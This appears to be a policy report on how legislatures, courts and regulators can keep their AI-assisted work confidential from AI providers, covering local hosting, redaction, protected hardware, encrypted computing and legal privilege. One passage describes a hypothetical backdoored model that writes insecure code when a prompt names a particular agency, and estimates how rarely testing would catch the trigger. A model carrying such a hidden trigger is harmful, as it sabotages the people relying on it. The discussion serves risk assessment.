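A model with no connection to its developer still has the refusals and leanings it learned in training, as Claude did at the Pentagon. If the weights are open, the public body's engineers can train the model further to change these. Two Republican committee chairs warn in a November report (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026) that anyone can strip the safeguards from a powerful Chinese model with a few thousand dollars of computing. They are right to worry about hackers, but a regulator investigating a cyberattack could legitimately use the same method. Leanings are much harder to remove than refusals because the engineers first have to notice them.

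Some refusals come from the public body's own software, not from an AI company's choice to withhold an answer. The Lisbon system checks whether a question concerns public services before it answers. It wrongly classified 6% of 252 questions about public services as off-topic and gave no useful answer to them.

A public body that runs a model on its own computers still depends on a developer for as long as it wants better versions, but it can choose when to switch and run the old and new versions side by side first. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) proposes that US agencies document each version of an AI system they use in their decisions. An update that in effect changes the rule the system applies would require new legal procedure. An agency could comply far more easily with a model on its own machines than with a hosted one that the provider may replace overnight.

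Technical support can still expose government text to the vendor. Software often records the request that caused a crash, so an engineer who sends the vendor an error log may also send a paragraph of a draft ruling. The engineer can avoid this by reproducing the fault with invented text, but that rule needs to be in place before the system fails, when staff may be rushed.

### How far open-weight models trail

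A body that insists on open weights gives up some capability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this loss on 3 December. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on an index that combines many tests.

| Model | Score | When a closed model first reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (best closed model) | 368 | – |
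| Kimi K3.1 Pro (best open-weight model, Chinese) | 337 | 93 days earlier |
| Amazon Ergo (best American open-weight model) | 323 | 177 days earlier |

The best open-weight model is about three months behind, and the best American one about six. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Raschka adds that AI companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, and a regulator could face one of those companies in court.

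Other estimates are similar or somewhat less favourable. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Perhaps some developers train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests. A legislature's own questions are private, so the larger gap may be closer to what its staff would experience.

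The gap between open and closed models hardly matters for much of an aide's work. Mozilla estimated in September that closed models can handle tasks that would take a person 8 to 12 hours, and that open models reach the same level about four months later. Either kind can handle much shorter tasks, such as summarising a bill or listing objections to a clause. The gap matters more when the regulator's opponent has the newest model and uses it to search a million documents for a defence.

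These estimates apply only to bodies that can run the largest open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). That is about 43 times as many as the Lisbon model has. The Lisbon model is based on Llama 3.3, which dates from December 2024, so a parliament that ran it today would be using a two-year-old model.

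### The dispute over Chinese models

The best open-weight model comes from Moonshot, a Chinese company, so an American or European public body would find it hard to choose. House chairs John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino warned on 20 November that American businesses are becoming dependent on Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. They compared the trend to the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later paid billions to replace. Their 12 recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

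Whether data would reach China depends on where the model runs. Moonshot receives whatever an aide types into a chatbot that Moonshot hosts, but it receives nothing if the legislature runs Kimi on its own server, because a file of parameters cannot open a network connection. The committees largely accept this. Airbnb told them it runs customised versions of a Chinese model on servers in the United States, and they said this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China, according to IANS.

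Other software on the server can still leak confidential information. An agent with web access, even one running an American model, could put a confidential phrase into a search query. Blocking outgoing connections would prevent this. China's military apparently values such isolation too, since one of its projects called for running models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet.

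Hosting a model locally does not prevent hidden behaviour. When the chairs opened their inquiry in April, they said that China's censorship regime trains these models and that the models introduce hidden vulnerabilities (House Select Committee on China, 2026). The November report argues that the models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

In principle, a developer could train a model to write insecure code only when the prompt names a particular agency. Suppose the triggering phrase appears in one prompt out of 100,000. If testers tried 10,000 ordinary prompts, the chance of hitting the phrase at least once would be:

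1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

Testers would do better if they guessed which triggers an attacker might choose, but they could never be sure they had covered them all. A legislature should therefore have people review any code the model writes and should not let the model act alone on important systems.

The chairs write that a company that adopts a model also brings in the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it, which is as true of OpenAI's models as of Moonshot's. An aide working on a bill about human rights in China has good reason to distrust Moonshot's model, Kimi, but a Chinese model might even give less partial advice on a bill to audit American AI companies. The chairs also accuse major Chinese developers of copying capabilities from American models. If they did, they may have copied some of the American models' leanings too.

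After the committees asked the delivery company DoorDash for documents, Chinese industry experts told the state newspaper Global Times that the lawmakers were driven mainly by politics and would raise costs for American companies and consumers (*US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash*, 2026). Both sides have an obvious interest in who supplies the world's AI, but their motives don't settle whether a particular model contains a trap.

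A public body may also run a Chinese model without knowing it. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's, and this became public only when an independent developer discovered it. The chairs therefore propose an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models behind a product. Such a list seems worthwhile regardless of one's view of a ban, because a regulator investigating an American developer also needs it to avoid using that developer's model.

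If a US legislature avoided Chinese models altogether, Ergo would be its best open-weight choice on Raschka's figures. The legislature would give up another 84 days of progress but worry much less about a foreign government. However, Amazon develops Ergo, and Congress also oversees Amazon.

### What it would cost a legislature

Branco and colleagues call their system affordable but don't give its price. They ran two copies of the 70-billion-parameter model on one machine, dividing its ten L40 GPUs (graphics chips) between them. They then measured how long people would wait for an answer of 100 tokens, or about 75 words.

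| People waiting at once | Typical wait | 95% of answers arrive within |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 500 | 60 seconds | 89 seconds |

When they ran a single copy of the model across all ten chips, it could not reliably serve 500 people.

These results allow a rough estimate for a legislature with 2,000 staff. Suppose each person sends 15 prompts a working day, three of them in the busiest hour. An average prompt has 1,000 tokens and an average answer 400 (about 300 words). In the busiest hour, the system has to produce 6,000 answers, so it needs to generate:

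6,000 × 400 / 3,600 ≈ 667 tokens per second

In the Lisbon test, one machine produced 100 answers of 100 tokens in about 30 seconds, or roughly 333 tokens per second. The legislature would therefore need two machines for average prompts. Four would allow for prompts with long bills attached, and a fifth would serve as a spare if one broke down. At the speed in the test, a full answer would take about a minute and a half, and the words would appear slightly more slowly than most people read.

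The prices below are assumptions, and the legislature replaces the machines after four years.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Five machines | $150,000 each | $187,500 |
| Electricity and cooling | 30 kilowatts all year at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour | $39,000 |
| Four engineers | $200,000 each | $800,000 |
| Total | | About $1.03 million |

This comes to about $510 a year for each member of staff. The engineers account for more than three-quarters of the cost, so a legislature that already runs its own email servers and needs to hire only two more would pay about $630,000 in total.

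A hosted model would be far cheaper. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for the model, the same prices as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Over 220 working days a year, the legislature would send 6.6 million prompts and pay about $40,000. If the model also wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the bill would rise to about $172,000. Running a weaker model on government-controlled computers would cost the legislature several times as much, and the extra money would mostly buy confidentiality.

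To run Kimi itself, the legislature would need different hardware. If each parameter takes up half a byte, as in the compressed Lisbon model, Kimi's parameters would fill 1,500 gigabytes. The ten chips in a Lisbon machine have 480 gigabytes in total, so four machines could barely hold one copy. If three specialised servers at $500,000 each are enough and use twice as much electricity, the total annual cost rises to about $1.25 million. That is only a fifth more than for the small model, because the engineers cost the same.

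A national legislature can afford that sum, but a county court with 30 employees cannot. Small courts could share a system and its cost, but their judges would then have to accept that someone outside the courthouse runs it.

### Who runs the machines

Whoever administers a local system can usually read what is stored on it. In a legislature, that administrator may know the aide who wrote a prompt and may owe their job to the party that controls the chamber, whereas a safety reviewer at an AI company handles text from strangers.

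If a minority-party aide asks a chatbot hosted by the legislature which parts of a farm bill the party could give up, the answer would be useful to the majority leader's office but not to OpenAI. On most bills, moving the chatbot in-house therefore takes the text away from a company with no stake in the bill and gives it to colleagues who have one. Unless the legislature also controls its own administrators, local hosting clearly improves confidentiality only for the small share of work that concerns AI companies.

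The problem is worse when the computers belong to another branch of government. In some countries the justice ministry supplies the courts' computers. If a judge there used the ministry's chatbot to test a draft that ruled against the government, people who work for the defendant might be able to read it. It would be safer for an AI company with no part in the case to host the chatbot.

If one branch of government runs a model on another branch's computers, the other branch could also switch it off. On 27 February 2026, after President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the General Services Administration announced that USAi, its shared AI platform, would suspend all Anthropic models immediately, according to Judge Lin's order in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. If a congressional committee investigating the Pentagon had relied on an executive-run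 platform for Claude, the president could have cut off its access with a general order that didn't mention the committee.

A regulator that runs the model on site, on its own machines, is not fully protected either. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to shield the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president. A president who wanted to know where an AI investigation was heading could now replace the agency head, to whom the administrators report. A president friendly to the company under investigation might then pass the information to it. No such case is publicly known. Presidents had ways to learn about agencies' work before chatbots, but saved prompts would show the lawyers' doubts in more detail than a briefing would.

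Caputo also points out that the federal government is cutting its expert workforce while agencies report more than 3,600 uses of AI. An agency that cannot hire four engineers will probably pay a contractor to run the system. The contractor's employees then get the administrators' access, and the contractor may also work for AI companies.

A public body can limit its administrators much as a contract limits a provider. It can delete conversations after a day unless the user saves them, require two people to approve any access to stored text, and send the access log to an office that doesn't manage the administrators. In a legislature, each party could receive the log for its own members' accounts. These rules are easier to enforce in-house, because the body can inspect its own server and dismiss its staff. They would work best if the administrators answered to a nonpartisan clerk or, in a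 court, to the judges.

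## Hiding the text from a provider that runs the model

A court that can't afford its own machines, or an agency that needs the newest closed model, has to send its text to a provider. It can remove revealing details first, choose a provider whose hardware is designed to stop the operator from reading the text, or encrypt the text so that the model can process it without decrypting it. Only the protected hardware currently offers both substantial secrecy and normal speed, and it works less well when the provider is the party the text must be hidden from.

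### Removing names before sending

Suppose a regulator is investigating an AI developer called Halden (an invented name), and one of its lawyers wants a chatbot's help with this memo:

> Ruth Maas thinks the research exemption could defeat our case against Halden over the July break-in at Lindau Hospital. She would settle for €40 million to avoid a hearing in March.

Redaction software on the lawyer's computer searches the memo for identifying details before anything leaves the office. It can find phone numbers by their pattern and names with a small language model. It replaces each detail with a label:

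> PERSON_1 thinks the research exemption could defeat our case against ORG_1 over the DATE_1 break-in at ORG_2. She would settle for €40 million to avoid a hearing in DATE_2.

*Redacting Personal Data* (2026) explains that the provider and its logs receive only the labels. *PromptGraph* (2026) describes a design in which the user keeps the table that links labels to names, and the user's software puts the names back into the answer.

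If Halden runs the chatbot, the labels hide very little from it. Halden knows which hospital its agents broke into and which exemption its lawyers have invoked, and the prompt came from the regulator's account. It also learns the settlement figure, which the software left in because a sum of money isn't personal data. The lawyer could hide the figure too, but then the chatbot couldn't judge whether the amount was defensible. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) makes the general point that a text can still reveal information after its identifiers are removed.

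Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, measured how much the remaining context reveals. They generated 822 interviews from public facts about real people and asked AI models, most of which had web search, to name the speakers. They then tested several kinds of redaction on 143 of the interviews, using 12 model set-ups.

| Change to the interview | Characters changed | Average success at naming the speaker |
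|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Names masked | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Names masked, then text paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Identifying passages removed | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Details replaced with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

With names masked, at least one set-up still identified the speaker in 85.3% of the interviews. Most of the clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and a period of years. These rates would be lower for most people, because the speakers all had public profiles and at least one set-up had already solved each of the 143 interviews. But *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) also linked 6 of 24 real, anonymised interviews with scientists to specific published works.

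The models in these tests had to pick one person out of everyone with a public profile. Halden only has to decide whether a memo is about Halden, which is much easier.

Careful anonymisation can keep other readers from identifying people. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) cites a study that found little risk of language models identifying people in well-anonymised Swiss court rulings. The parties would presumably still recognise their own cases.

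The lawyer could go further and have a small local model rewrite the whole question, as Uzor, Al-Qudah and colleagues (2025) propose in *Guarding Your Conversations*. They tested this on health questions and report that the answers stayed about as good. A question such as "How do courts interpret research exemptions in safety laws?" would tell Halden little, but the answer would be less useful to a lawyer working on a particular case. False details would be worse for legal work, because the advice would be based on the wrong facts.

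An office can also hide who is asking by sending its prompts through a company that removes account names and network addresses. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tested whether a provider could match such prompts to users it already knew. The provider could link at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of the known programmers, but for at most about 10% of the known users of a general chatbot. Rewriting the prompts did little to prevent these matches.

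At the setting used, the method also wrongly matched up to 10% of people the provider had never seen. With 500 known chatbot users and 500 strangers, it would correctly identify about 50 of the users and could misidentify up to 50 of the strangers. A company could hardly rely on one match, but it might combine the match with the content of the prompt.

### Processing inside protected hardware

Confidential computing gives the model the full text but is meant to prevent the provider's staff from reading it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a current version that combines a protected area on an Intel processor with Nvidia graphics chips. A law clerk's draft ruling would pass through such a system roughly as follows.

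1. **Protected area.** The processor sets aside part of its memory and encrypts it with keys that the server's operating system never has. An administrator who inspects this memory sees only encrypted data.
2. **Attestation.** The hardware calculates a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The clerk's computer compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs and refuses to continue if it doesn't match.
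3. **Key exchange.** The clerk's computer and the protected area agree on a secret key. The signed report can include the protected area's public key, so that the provider can't substitute its own.
4. **Processing.** The draft is decrypted only inside the protected area, where the model works on it as ordinary text. The hardware also encrypts the connections to and between the graphics chips.
5. **Deletion.** The software encrypts the answer for the clerk, then erases the draft and the key.

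The deletion step depends on the program. If the approved software logs every prompt, the attestation will be genuine, but the provider will still have the draft. Somebody therefore has to read the program's code, and read it again after every update.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The device checks the servers' software against a public log and encrypts each request so that only those servers can read it. Apple publishes the software for researchers to inspect, gives its staff no way to log in and read requests, and designed the servers to delete the data after answering. A relay run by another company hides the user's network address. Google announced a similar system for Gemini models, Private AI Compute, in November 2025.

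Apple and Google built these systems mainly for features on people's own devices. Pham and colleagues consider such systems too closely tied to certain models or providers to be a general solution. A court that wants to use a particular closed model on a long draft would need that model's developer to offer it through such a system.

The slowdown is usually tolerable. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) found that protection reduced output on Nvidia's H100 chip by 4% to 8%. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) measured larger losses on the same chip, 15.0% for one model and 17.5% for another. The paper reports these as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the slower speed, which gives the extra hardware a provider would need to do the same work. Answers also took 22% to 28% longer to begin.

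Asad and Grunseid measured a speed loss of 1% to 3% on Nvidia's newer B200 chip with well-configured software, but 30% to 40% with some standard set-ups. They work for Confidential.ai, which probably has a commercial interest in low figures. They tested speed and assumed that the security works.

### Physical attacks and remaining trust

In 2025 researchers published several attacks on protected hardware by people with access to the server itself.

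| Attack | Access needed | What it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Brief physical access, with equipment costing about $50 | Intel and AMD protections on servers with older memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access and administrator control, with equipment costing under $1,000 | Intel and AMD protections on servers with newer memory, including keys that sign attestation reports |
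| StackWarp (2026) | Administrator control, but no physical access | AMD's protected virtual machines, until the operator installs a fix |

TEE.fail is the most worrying of these for an overseer, because someone with a stolen signing key could produce a valid-looking report for a machine with no protection. The clerk's computer would then send the draft to that machine.

Chipmakers generally don't promise that their products will stop physical attacks. This is reasonable if the threat is a remote hacker, but the company an overseer is worried about may own the data centre. Google's protected hardware protects a regulator less well when it is investigating Google than when it is investigating Anthropic, because Anthropic's staff don't have physical access to Google's machines.

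The protection makes the text harder to read even for the servers' owner. An employee with access to a stored prompt could open it in seconds, whereas a physical attack requires tampering with a server and hiding this from colleagues. Apple also tries to prevent anyone from steering a particular user's requests to a particular machine, so an attacker who had tampered with one server would have to wait for the right request to arrive. An agency that rents reserved servers loses this advantage.

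The office also has to trust the chipmaker, which controls the root of the signing keys, and whoever wrote the software that checks the attestation. If the clerk uses the provider's own website, the provider supplies that software and could give one customer a version that skips the check. A court could avoid this by installing a checking program from an independent supplier. Even then, the provider can still see billing records and any traffic patterns that encryption doesn't hide.

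### Computing on encrypted text

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. For example, a user who wants to add 3 and 5 could multiply both by a secret 10 and send 30 and 50. The server adds them and returns 80, and the user divides by 10 to get 8. Real schemes are far more secure and also handle multiplication. Addition and multiplication together are enough to approximate everything a language model does.

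Only the user holds the key, so this method doesn't depend on a chipmaker or a locked building. According to *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the provider still learns the length of the prompt and how long the calculation took. The paper also assumes that the provider runs the agreed calculation. A dishonest provider couldn't read the draft but might run a different model on it.

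The method is too slow for drafting. Fan and colleagues needed 366.4 seconds to process a 128-token prompt (about 100 words) with Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for a prompt of that length on one chip of the same type, and 25.3 seconds on eight.

Writing the answer takes much longer, because the model produces one token at a time. Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ROSETTA*, put the time for a single token from Llama-3-8B at 5.2 to 6.8 minutes on an Nvidia A100 chip, depending on the length of the text. At the faster speed, a 300-word answer of 400 tokens would take:

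400 × 5.2 minutes ≈ 35 hours

In most such systems, the user's computer must also stay online to decrypt and choose each token. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) describes a system that runs the whole process on the server. It took 77 minutes to process the prompt and then 544 seconds per token, even with the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

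Progress is fast, but Yu and colleagues' system would have to become about 3,000 times faster to write ten tokens a second. In *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems*, d'Aliberti, Gronberg and Kovba (2023) thought the method realistic for smaller models when users can wait, which is still about right. A system by You and colleagues can run BERT-Base, a small model typically used to classify text, in about 5 seconds on eight H100 chips. But an office could run BERT-Base, or even Llama-3-8B, on a good desktop computer without sending the text anywhere. Encrypted computing would be most valuable for the large closed models that an office can't run itself, but it is furthest from usable for those models.

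### Monitoring for abuse without reading prompts

A provider that cannot read prompts cannot have its staff review them. Redaction interferes little with review because the provider still sees most of the text. With protected hardware, automatic classifiers can run alongside the model and send out only a warning, but somebody then has to interpret the warning.

Suppose a provider handles a million prompts a day, of which 100 are part of an attack. Its classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, so it raises about 1,095 alarms, of which about 1,000 are false. Today human reviewers can read the flagged prompts to tell which alarms are real. If nobody may read them, the provider has to ignore the alarms or act against many innocent customers, including any regulator who has pasted in the records of a cyberattack.

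A larger model inside the protected area could recheck the alarms. If it dismissed 90% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real ones, about 86 real and 100 false alarms would remain. This would be a large improvement, but if the provider suspended every account on the list, more than half of the suspensions would still be wrong.

The customer's own staff could review the rest, as in Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. This works well when a hacker has stolen a court's login, because the court also wants to catch the hacker. It fails when the customer is misusing the model. Anthropic linked one account to officials of the United Arab Emirates who were using Claude to profile members of the European Parliament. If the officials' own agency had reviewed the alarms, the same secrecy that would protect the Parliament's deliberation might have kept Anthropic from finding out about the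 spying.

Providers could offer concealment only to customers they have vetted, and keep human review for everyone else. A parliament or a court with a public record would be fairly safe to approve, though a security agency might pass the same formal checks. Vetting also gives the AI company a say in which of its overseers get privacy. An independent body could make that decision instead.

Software that deletes each prompt after answering cannot detect an attack spread over many requests. To detect one, it could store an encrypted history that only the protected program can open, or use storage that the customer controls, as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing does. Either way, the office loses some of the benefit of immediate deletion.

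Attestation could make automatic monitoring more trustworthy. If the approved fingerprint covers the classifier and its instructions, the provider can't secretly add "AI regulation" to the list of topics that raise an alarm. Publishing the instructions would help attackers evade the classifier, so the provider could show them privately to an independent auditor. The auditor would publish only the fingerprint of the version it had checked.

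Encrypted computing does not allow such an arrangement. The provider could run a classifier on the encrypted prompt, but the result would also be encrypted, and only the user, who might be the attacker, could read it.

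## Legal privilege, compelled disclosure and public records

Legal privilege lets a person or public body refuse to hand over certain communications in legal proceedings, but it does not stop a provider from reading what is in its own storage. If a judge tests a draft ruling on a chatbot whose developer is the defendant, the developer's lawyers have no right to demand the draft from the court, but the draft may be in the developer's misuse log for 30 days.

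Privilege can help after the developer's lawyers have read the draft, but only if someone finds out. A court could then remove the lawyers from the case or forbid them to use the draft. Privilege works best against outsiders who ask for the text openly.

### How outsiders reach a provider's records

US investigators who want a user's data from an online service normally rely on the Stored Communications Act of 1986. A subpoena, which usually needs no judge's approval, is enough for basic account data such as names and login times. To get the text of messages, they generally need a warrant, which a judge grants only on probable cause. It isn't settled whether every chatbot falls under this law, but OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* follows the same division.

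Investigators can also tell a provider to keep the records it has while they seek an order. The law, published on the US government's GovInfo site, requires the provider to keep them for 90 days, and for another 90 if investigators renew the request. If a provider normally deletes its logs after 30 days and the demand arrived on day 29, a draft ruling in those logs could be kept for 209 days. The law also protects providers from lawsuits for obeying a valid order, so the court that wrote the draft could not sue the provider for handing it over under one.

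OpenAI's figures for 2026 come from its page *Trust & transparency*, and Anthropic publishes a similar report.

| Government requests | OpenAI, July–December 2025 | OpenAI, January–June 2026 | Anthropic, July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For content | 75 (62 led to disclosure) | 146 | 2 (both led to disclosure) |
| For account data only | 224 (146 led to disclosure) | 620 | 20 (7 led to disclosure) |
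| In emergencies | 10 (1 led to disclosure) | 28 | 0 |

These numbers are very small for services with so many users, and they don't show whether any of the accounts belonged to officials. But requests to OpenAI for content nearly doubled in six months, and requests for account data almost tripled. Even without any content, login times could show which weeks a regulator was busy.

Under its *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), OpenAI gives data to governments only in response to valid legal process or when it believes someone faces death or serious injury. It also answers valid subpoenas in civil lawsuits, after notifying the user "where legally possible and appropriate" (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic asks agencies to approach the customer directly where possible. An office that receives the demand itself can claim privilege before anyone hands over its text, but a provider may not know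 that the text could be privileged.

Sometimes a judge orders the provider to keep the demand secret from the customer. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Judge James Boasberg approved subpoenas for several US senators' phone records during special counsel Jack Smith's investigation of President Trump's challenges to the 2020 election, and ordered the phone companies not to tell the senators. Phone records show who called whom and when. If investigators had a warrant, a similar demand to a chatbot provider could produce the drafts of a bill.

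### The CLOUD Act and foreign institutions

European institutions often ask providers to store their data in Europe, but this gives limited protection against American investigators. Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, a US provider must hand over data it controls in response to a valid US order, wherever it stores the data. A warrant served on OpenAI in California could therefore cover a European Commission lawyer's prompts on a server in Frankfurt. Anton Carniaux of Microsoft France told the French Senate in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French public data would never go to US authorities without France's consent, though he added that this had not happened.

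The CLOUD Act also lets investigators from countries that have signed an agreement with the United States, such as Britain and Australia, send orders for data directly to American providers without going through the US Justice Department each time. The orders must concern serious crime and may not target Americans or people in the United States. British police could request a suspect's chats this way, but not those of an aide in Washington.

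In findings printed in the U.S. Code's *Stored Communications Act* (2018), Congress recognised that one country may order a provider to disclose data while another forbids it. The act lets a provider ask a US court to cancel or narrow a demand if the customer is neither American nor living in the United States, and if complying could break the law of a country that has a data-access agreement with the United States. The EU opened negotiations on such an agreement in 2019. Without one, a provider serving the European Commission would have to rely on the looser principle that courts should respect other countries' interests.

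### The order to preserve deleted ChatGPT logs

Private litigants can also change what a provider stores. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and other publishers followed. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence that it reproduces their work, and complained that OpenAI was deleting some of the logs.

In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything. She asked whether the company could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May it still had not said it would do so without an order (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). On 13 May she directed it to preserve "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

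The order applied to the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to ordinary API customers, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for educational institutions, or API customers with zero data retention. If an aide had discussed a bill in a personal account that June and then deleted the chat, OpenAI would still have had to keep it.

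OpenAI asked District Judge Sidney Stein to reconsider. He refused in June, saying it was a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they are using the model to infringe copyright (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025)). OpenAI's duty to save new data ended on 26 September, after 136 days, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI agreed to keep the data it had already saved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and to continue saving data from accounts linked to dozens of listed websites.

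In October 2025 OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the saved data, and only to meet legal obligations. These limits are sensible, but an official investigating OpenAI might be uneasy that the team includes the company's lawyers.

### From storage to disclosure

The publishers also wanted to read the logs. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the Times first asked for 1.4 billion conversations. The dispute later narrowed to a sample of 20 million. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats, but Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed. Stein upheld her decision in January 2026 (ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*).

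According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Wang relied on three safeguards for users' privacy: the removal of identifying details, a court order limiting what the parties could do with the logs, and a sample that was small compared with the tens of billions of chats OpenAI held.

The third safeguard is weaker for a frequent user. If OpenAI drew the 20 million at random from 20 billion, each chat had a 0.1% chance of selection. For an official with 500 chats among them, the chance that the sample included at least one was:

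1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%

The publishers would not see the official's name, but removing names often leaves enough context to identify a person or a case. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). Other companies face such demands too. OpenAI says Anthropic was willing to produce five million conversations in its own case.

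In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI (ABC News (2026), *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). In their motion, News Plaintiffs (2026) accuse the company of deleting or compressing billions of conversations so that nobody could search them, and of continuing to delete logs after Wang's order. They also allege that OpenAI told the court it could not search its logs for particular content when it had already done so. These are an opponent's accusations, and much of the testimony behind them is blacked out in the public version of the motion. In November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case, which they say covers 10.8 million works, needs a trial (Rijo (2026), *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

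The accusation about searching matters most to an overseer. If it is true, a company misdescribed what it could do with stored chats even when a judge asked, and a regulator would have less power than a judge to find out.

The case also shows that a court order can override a promise to delete data. The order immediately suspended OpenAI's normal 30-day limit. The court excluded enterprise customers, but it could have included them. Customers with zero retention were better protected because OpenAI had no stored text to preserve.

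### Deliberative process privilege

US agencies can withhold internal advice under the deliberative process privilege. Judges developed it for lawsuits, and Congress included it in the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to agency records. The privilege covers only material that was produced before a decision and was part of the discussion that led to it. In 2021 the Supreme Court applied the privilege to two wildlife agencies' draft opinions on a proposed environmental rule, because the drafts did not yet represent the agencies' settled view.

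The deliberative process privilege would clearly cover a prompt in which a regulator asks whether it could defend a $35 million settlement. It probably would not cover a request to summarise a company's annual report, since it generally excludes facts. It also stops protecting a document that the agency adopts as its policy. In a lawsuit, a judge can override the privilege if the other side's need is strong enough, or deny it where there is good reason to suspect government misconduct. The privilege no longer blocks a freedom of information request once the record is 25 years old.

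Zero retention keeps an agency's questions out of an AI company's storage, but a company under investigation could still request the agency's chat logs, as any member of the public can. To withhold the logs, the agency would need this privilege or the separate exemption for law enforcement records.

### Judges' drafts and notes

The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to the federal courts or to Congress. A litigant who wanted a judge's prompts would need a subpoena, and judges have long refused to explain in testimony how they reached a decision. The Supreme Court supported that refusal in 1904, in *Fayerweather v. Ritch*.

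Courts have rarely ruled on how far this protection extends to notes and messages. In 2012 the highest court of Massachusetts gave judges an absolute privilege for their thoughts about a case and their discussions with colleagues and staff. A federal appeals court took a narrower view in 1986, when a committee was investigating Judge Alcee Hastings. The court accepted that judges' communications with their staff are privileged, but let the committee obtain the evidence because its need outweighed the privilege. The statute of the EU's Court of Justice explicitly requires the court's deliberations to remain secret.

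The Massachusetts privilege does not cover improper outside influence or private contact with one party, and this exception could apply to a judge's use of a chatbot. If an AI developer won a case and the loser claimed that the developer's chatbot had swayed the judge, the prompts and answers would be the obvious evidence, and the judge might have to produce them.

### The Speech or Debate Clause

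Under the US Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for what they say in debate. The Supreme Court has extended this protection to other legislative acts, such as voting and preparing reports, and in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) to aides who help with them. An aide who asks a chatbot which clauses of an audit bill the sponsor could give up is doing legislative work, but one who asks for a list of local television stations probably isn't. The clause doesn't protect press releases, and a member who takes a bribe can't use it to avoid prosecution.

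Courts disagree about whether the Speech or Debate Clause stops investigators from seeing legislative papers or only stops prosecutors from using them as evidence. In 2007 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the FBI had violated the clause by reading legislative papers in Representative William Jefferson's office before he could object. In 2015 the Third Circuit considered a warrant to Google for Representative Chaka Fattah's Gmail account and held that the clause bars the use of protected emails as evidence but not their disclosure to investigators. By that reasoning, prosecutors could obtain an aide's chats from OpenAI and read them, as long as they did not use the legislative ones as evidence.

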